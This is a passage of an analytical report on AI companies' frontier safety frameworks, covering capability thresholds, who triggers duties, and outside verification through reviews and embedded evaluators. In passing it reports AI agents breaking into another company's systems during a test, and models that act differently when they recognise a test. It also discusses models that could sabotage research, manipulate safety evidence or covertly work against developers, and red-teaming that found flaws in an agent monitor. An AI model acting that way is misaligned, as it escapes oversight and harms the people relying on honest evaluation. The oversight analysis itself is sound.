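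In a chapter on American trade associations, Nash points out that environmental codes emerged only in industries that the public and the government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Companies under that pressure might have improved without a code, which would make codes look better than they are. Dirtier companies are also more likely to join, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so adjusting all the results in one direction would be a mistake.

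Even with those problems, the comparative evidence is strongest for outside measurement. Darnall and Sides found a much larger gap for self-monitored programmes, and Short and Toffel found that companies followed through more under close surveillance. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which Andrew King looks back on this research, also lists impartial checks among the features effective programmes share. There is comparative support for legal pressure too, from the charity's 161 schemes and the reviews of food policy, but it seems to work better as steady supervision than as a threat to get companies to sign.

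The evidence for penalties is limited. Responsible Care failed without effective penalties, but it also lacked other features, and none of these studies isolates the effect of a fine or an expulsion. The evidence for specific duties is slightly stronger. The comparison of games and music supports them, and the World Health Organization's review of food marketing found favourable results more often where companies used common nutrition criteria than where each wrote its own.

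The evidence for outside triggers and for limits on leaving consists of case histories. There is no good comparison between codes that differ only in who controls the trigger. The cases on leaving are at least consistent, since companies such as X escaped their duties under a code once they left it.

Rewriting can also improve a code. King found that the more effective programmes gave members a forum for negotiating new rules, because a programme needs to adjust as it grows. The British advertising code and the American food pledges both became stricter through revision. A ban on changes would have prevented that, so it is probably better to require an outsider's consent before a company weakens a promise.

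## Triggers: what brings a lab's duties into force

Under the EU's hate speech code, a platform's duty to review a post began when someone outside the company reported it. Most duties in a frontier safety framework begin when the company decides that one of its own models has become dangerous enough, and the company also defines that threshold and chooses the tests. Outsiders can contribute evidence but usually can't start the process, so a company that wants to avoid a duty has several chances to do so.

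### From threat to declaration

OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, shows how a threshold leads to a decision. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes most of the steps.

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI develops its own threat models, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves them. For cyberattacks, the company studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced ways to break in, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery.

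OpenAI defines a model's cybersecurity capability as "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses that matter in practice. Both descriptions leave plenty of room for interpretation.

The tests are more precise. OpenAI used three benchmarks, one for each skill. In the most realistic one, the model attacked simulated computer networks in 15 scenarios, and it passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed eight. OpenAI treats good results on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice the attack.

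Somebody therefore has to judge what the results mean, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership do this. They had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be rated High, but it scored 87 percent on the consistency benchmark, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. The benchmark had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. A difference that small could easily be luck, though OpenAI also had other evidence.

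The last step is the declaration, which brings the safeguards into force. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It could have argued the opposite by citing a test of multi-stage attacks in which Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI's precaution was sensible, and it is some evidence that companies don't always use their discretion to avoid a duty.

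Anthropic also keeps the decision inside the company. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), company experts draft a "Risk Report", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report after these two have approved it. They must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

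Outsiders may not even be able to tell who does the assessment. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outsiders may also think that a model has crossed a threshold before the company does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), several experts said the hack appeared to put OpenAI's models at "Critical", the highest level in its framework. They may have been wrong, since the definition requires a novel attack on a hardened target or the ability to break into many well-protected systems. OpenAI had rated its existing models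 High, and the experts' opinion had no formal effect, whether or not it was right.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Astra then got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical. So a company can reach an unwelcome conclusion fairly quickly even when it controls the process.

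### Five companies' thresholds

The table compares the risks that five companies cover and their main thresholds for biological or chemical weapons. The entries for companies other than Anthropic come mostly from METR's December 2025 comparison, and some of those companies may have changed their wording since.

| Company | Risks covered | Weapons threshold | When it tests or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
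| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Before release, and during development in Astra's case |
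| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Policy has a timetable |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Small groups of low or moderate skill could succeed at complex laboratory work | Policy has a timetable |
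| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Mostly scores on benchmarks | No timetable |

The thresholds for weapons are broadly similar, but the companies measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines matter because each new model usually adds only a little to the previous one. If a company compared every model with the best one already on the market, its models could go from harmless to extremely dangerous without ever crossing a threshold. Meta's framework is more exposed to this problem because its threshold is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model that only matched a competitor's dangerous model might not meet it.

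The labs' lists of risks also differ. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the one area in which OpenAI has declared a model Critical. OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion until *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved the subject to other policies. A separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet its regulatory obligations still covers harmful manipulation, so the law may cause a company to address a risk that it had left out of its own framework.

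xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which should make its thresholds easier for an outsider to check. But its framework describes these as thresholds that it "may utilize", which is hardly a commitment. A precise number doesn't help much if the company can decide not to use it.

Outside researchers have also scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyse them, respond to them and govern the process. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

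Aviation is a demanding comparison for an industry that began writing these documents in 2023, and another team might have chosen different weights. A more useful figure is 54 percent, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The low scores therefore don't come only from asking for things that nobody knows how to do. The main weakness was vagueness, which made it difficult for the researchers to predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell whether it had kept a commitment.

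### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The hardest threshold to measure is probably Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The concern is that AI systems could speed up their own development so much that all the other dangers arrive in quick succession. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

- its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five;
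- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that are likely to include automated research.

The first test is strict, since a model that could replace all but a handful of the researchers would not meet it. The second test might apply to such a model. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

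Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make that computing power three times as effective. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would give

9 × 9 = 81

so the rate has doubled when the scaleup in one year is 81-fold, not 18-fold.

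Doubling the pace at which methods improve may not be enough to meet this threshold. Suppose automated research improves methods but doesn't help the company get chips any faster, so computing power still triples each year. For the total to reach 81, methods would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. If automation only doubled their pace, methods would improve 9-fold and the total would be 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

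To apply the test, Anthropic needs a measure of overall AI capability that remains meaningful as models improve, and a baseline rate of progress. It uses two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Once AI does much of the work, nobody can collect new data on progress without it, so the expected rate depends increasingly on guesswork. Anthropic also has to separate the effect of automation from that of hiring more people or buying more chips, though it only has to find the link to automation plausible, which is a fairly cautious standard.

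A July 2026 revision settled how Anthropic's threshold applies when AI tools only prevent a slowdown. If progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without the tools, but they keep it at 9-fold, then AI has doubled what the rate would otherwise have been, because a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that half of a company's progress could come from AI without crossing the threshold.

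OpenAI's threshold in this area is much lower. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets this standard. The two companies use very different definitions, so someone who compared only their announcements might think that OpenAI's models were well ahead in automating research.

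### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels used to come with specific lists of required protections, but the current policy has no such list for future models. Anthropic found these lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. For the lower weapons threshold, for example, the developer should make a strong argument that neither access to the model nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safety engineers call a structured argument like this, together with its evidence, a safety case.

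The change began in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance. It would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

Requiring a developer to argue that its model is safe has an advantage over a fixed test, because the developer should then consider whether its tests understated the model's ability. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, because AI may be doing much of the safety analysis by then.

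The disadvantage is that a "strong argument" has no pass mark. Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments, but for now its own executives do.

Anthropic puts the recommended arguments in a column of "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. A second column contains its own plans. If its models reach the automated research threshold, those plans include keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work and running systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It promises to achieve the level of safety in the first column only in some situations that depend on its competitors.

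As a result, some of Anthropic's clearest triggers are now deadlines. It has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of what its models can do. Anyone can check whether the report appeared, but it is much harder to judge whether its argument is sound.

### Changing the threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research several times. The table uses the change log in the current policy.

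| Date | Change to the research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | It splits the threshold into full automation of entry-level research work and dramatic acceleration of progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the whole policy |
| April 2026 | It revises how it defines the threshold |
| July 2026 | It rules out cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows |

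Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The equivalent 2025 threshold applied if a model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The current one applies if a model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is broader because it covers teams without state backing. But it also requires the model to stand in for the specialist throughout the design and use of the weapon, which could make the threshold harder to reach. The revision therefore doesn't seem to simply favour Anthropic.

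The change to the research threshold looks more convenient for Anthropic. In 2025, automating entry-level research was enough to cross the lower threshold, but the current policy requires AI to fully substitute for the research staff or double the rate of progress. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds, and it had one in 2025. In its defence, the main worry behind the 2025 threshold was that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, and the current policy has a separate threshold for that.

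Anthropic says that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and described the April changes as mostly clarifications. The 81-fold example suggests that the difficulty is real. But a company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. The company sees the test results first, and it can usually find a respectable reason to amend an inconvenient definition. Each amendment might improve the definition and still make the threshold harder to reach.

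Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart, because a company is most likely to notice that a definition is poor when it has to apply it. The public change log helps, since it shows what changed and gives Anthropic's reasons. But the company doesn't need outsiders' consent to change a definition. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. A new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. It would be more reassuring if a looser definition applied only to models the company had not yet begun to test.

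### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company that can choose how to read a threshold may not need to change its text. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, it put in place safeguards against misuse. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the rating also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It alleged OpenAI had released the model without them. California law had just begun to require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach could lead to fines.

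OpenAI replied that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company considered the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company had given this interpretation in the system card, and it believed that the model lacked such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous.

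AI Lab Watch's summary of the framework gives each side some support. It lists safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, which favours the Midas Project. But it limits them to large-scale use inside the company, and adds "probably". If an outsider who had studied the framework closely was unsure what it required, the wording was probably ambiguous. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and could have clarified the wording before the company had a model whose release depended on the answer.

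Long-range autonomy was also a poor condition, because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it. The company had listed it as an area where it was still developing tests, and instead used substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Its system card said the model's results in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached a dangerous level, but it makes the company's confidence harder to accept.

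OpenAI also seems to have used two standards of proof for the same release. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but for autonomy it was satisfied that the model had not demonstrated the capability. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's practice later moved towards what the Midas Project wanted. By August 2026 the company required monitoring for unauthorised behaviour in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where its more capable models used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Hugging Face incident seems to have been the main reason for the change.

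### Compared with a 24-hour rule

Anyone who sent a notice under the hate speech code knew when the 24-hour period began. Outsiders can't time an AI company's response to a threshold this way, because only the company knows when its tests first gave it reason to worry.

Some of the companies' newer duties have deadlines. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Both rules are specific enough to break, but each deadline runs from an alert or a decision inside the company, so an outsider would need internal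 records to know whether the company had met it.

Incidents that affect people outside the company are harder to keep private. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, although it had not yet declared any model Critical. A framework could make such an incident a trigger by itself, requiring the company to publish an assessment by a set deadline. The company would still do the assessment, but outsiders would know when it was due.

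## Verification: who checks a lab's claims

Most duties in a frontier safety framework depend on test results and decisions inside the company, so outsiders usually need the company's permission to check them. Outsiders could check compliance with some industry content codes without permission. The FTC sent teenagers into shops, and anti-racism groups could report a post to Facebook and time the response. AI companies have given outsiders much more access since 2025, and some of the resulting reports were unflattering. But the companies still choose who checks them and can keep much of the evidence from being published.

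### Five kinds of checking

The table lists the main kinds of checking, roughly from the least independent to the most. In an external review, people outside a company assess its safety claims. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

| Kind of check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who can redact | Who publishes |
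|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | The company uses its own staff | Whatever the staff can see | The company | The company |
| Invited testing of a model | The company | The model, often for a short time | Depends on the agreement | The company, the tester or both |
| External review of a risk report (Anthropic) | Anthropic, with its Trust's approval | A nearly complete report | Anthropic, for confidential information | The reviewer |
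| Review of compliance with the framework (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | No promise to publish |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Anthropic, but it has no veto | The evaluator |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models and records, and some staff | OpenAI | Mostly the assessor |

A company's own report can draw on the most information, but readers have to trust the people who gain most from a good result. Reports under the EU's disinformation code had the same weakness, but their common template let readers compare TikTok's count of fake accounts with Meta's. AI companies' reports are harder to compare because the companies often use different tests and define their thresholds differently.

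When a lab invites outsiders to test its models, the testers bring their own methods. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. But testers may get very little time. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue goals of their own, had three days with OpenAI's Astra. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the results were not substantial evidence either way. Such a short test can hardly rule out a danger, though it might find one.

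Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research found in joint work with OpenAI. Testers under the hate speech code suspected that platforms' staff behaved differently during the official testing period, and could check by testing again afterwards. This check is harder to use on a model that can recognise a test from its content.

### When Anthropic has to get a review

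Anthropic's Risk Reports cover its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Each report is current to within 30 days of its publication. The company may redact the public version for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full report and could object if the public version were misleading.

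Under its policy, Anthropic has to get an external review only if two conditions hold:

- the company concludes that a model in the report has crossed its threshold for automated AI research;
- the redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the second condition holds. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic must then arrange one, though it may be private. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer too. These powers give it real influence, although it is part of Anthropic's own governance.

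The reviewers work under fairly strict rules. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have relatives or partners there. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, removing only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks them to publish comments within 30 days, assessing the report's reasoning and whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the report or the way Anthropic treated them.

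The first condition is the weakest, because a company most needs outside review when it says it is just below a threshold, and the policy doesn't require one then unless the Trust asks. Anthropic has invited more review than it had to. METR reviewed a pilot risk report in October 2025 and has reviewed several others since.

Those reviews changed what Anthropic wrote. For the pilot, METR received drafts with and without redactions and obtained more evidence from Anthropic, and both sides revised their documents as a result. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR then published a second review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal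 review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Revision before publication probably improves a report, but it also hides how flawed the first draft was. Unless the reviewer explains what changed, readers can't tell whether the review corrected a footnote or fixed the main argument. METR's appendix on the differences between its two reviews of the February report is useful for this reason.

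### What outsiders could check in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. An outsider can check the report's publication date, follow its reasoning and test the models that Anthropic sells.

Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. The test measures the ability that matters most for the automated research threshold, and an outsider who tested only released models would have missed the highest of these scores.

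METR read the private version of Anthropic's report, which was less confident than the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet made it twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

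The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether progress has doubled, so the uncertainty matters much more at an estimate of 1.97 than it would at 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

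Review is mandatory only if the threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic decides whether it has. If Anthropic gets that wrong, it could also be freed from the review that might catch the mistake. In this case, METR caught the discrepancy because Anthropic had allowed a review anyway.

The review was also slow. METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. It was part of a larger project, so a review of the report alone might have been quicker. But a company improving its models rapidly may have replaced them by the time a review appears.

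### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In the larger project, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

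METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR was even less certain of its guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

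Readers would need to see the underlying evidence to judge whether "about twice" was a fair conclusion from such a wide range. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

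The redactions were probably heavy because anything that explains why Anthropic's research sped up would interest its competitors. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Confidentiality seems to be a bigger obstacle for some safety questions than for others, and it may be the biggest for automated research.

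Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October, two weeks before METR finished. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided six METR employees with company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the conclusions, as Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

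"Employee-like" access can still be limited. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its eleven-week assessment. Most of the assessment took place before the October announcement, so the six evaluators may get more access.

Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is useful, but METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't remove them.

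### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table uses their announcements and the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

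| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within that run |
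| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; public results for released models only |

These are worthwhile subjects, and the assessors get access that ordinary testers usually don't. Transluce, for example, will see models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem) and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the training run.

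But the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to allow more access.

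Access to employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This rule probably discourages employees from taking complaints about the company to Apollo.

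OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Those relationships may deepen, as Transluce and OpenAI already intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

### Vetoes, redactions and delays

A company can weaken an outside report without blocking it. It can remove the evidence, prevent the evaluator from writing about certain models, or delay publication until the findings no longer matter.

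OpenAI and Anthropic can both redact confidential information. Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss the limits of its work as essential. METR has a similar right at Anthropic, and without it readers would not know that most of the best evidence on research speed was missing.

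OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule has a reasonable case behind it, since one employee's account may be wrong and a company takes a risk when it signs a false statement. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself.

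The most worrying restriction is in Transluce's agreement, which bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models can be more capable than anything on sale, and the company may be using them to build their successors. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's executives will see them, but the public won't.

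*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that a company's safety argument is wrong, because the public would want to know before the model is released.

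No findings had come out of OpenAI's four pilots by early December 2026. In an earlier, smaller exercise, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems in a similar exercise that spring. METR published summaries of both exercises, so these companies do sometimes let outsiders publish unfavorable findings.

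### Was the process followed, and is the model safe?

Checking that a company followed its own process is much easier than checking that its model is safe. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year to check whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its safety policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A reviewer of this kind could check whether the Risk Report came out on time, whether the board and the Trust received it, and whether Anthropic disclosed its redactions. These are mostly yes-or-no questions, and a competent accounting firm could probably answer many of them. But Anthropic could pass this review even if its tests were weak, as some of its early ones were.

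Compliance can also be hard to judge. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would first have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required.

METR's reviews of Risk Reports go further by examining whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, an auditor says only that nothing came to light to suggest that a claim was wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has tested enough to say that the claim is right in all important respects. A three-day test of a model can't provide even limited assurance for a broad claim about safety. An embedded team could in time provide reasonable assurance for narrower claims, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all the activity it should.

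Neither level would guarantee that a model is safe. A financial auditor can count a company's cash, but there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a new model will help cause a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but this is one expert judgement supporting another. METR's judgement is more credible because it had seen private evidence and was willing to disagree on the threshold.

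Anthropic proposes that, in the long term, third parties decide which AI developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Governments could require this by law, and until then auditors or standards bodies could do it by voluntary agreement. Current reviewers can criticise Anthropic's safety argument but cannot reject it. The third parties would be more like Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can refuse an industry's draft code.

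### Secrecy, scarce auditors and money

Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders their secrets, because an evaluator with deep access is another target for spies and thieves. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It shares facts about unreleased models only with the researchers who need them, and those researchers refer to the models by codenames. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

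Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware as ways for an evaluator to test a model without either side revealing everything to the other. These methods might suit a fixed test better than an embedded assessment, which depends on people asking unplanned questions.

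There are also very few qualified evaluators. METR is reviewing Anthropic's reports, has staff inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. If METR has a blind spot, several companies' safety claims may go unchallenged on the same point. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, while METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in those businesses believing that AI is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that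 there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Donations make auditors less dependent on payment from the labs they audit. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. He adds that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence of independence.

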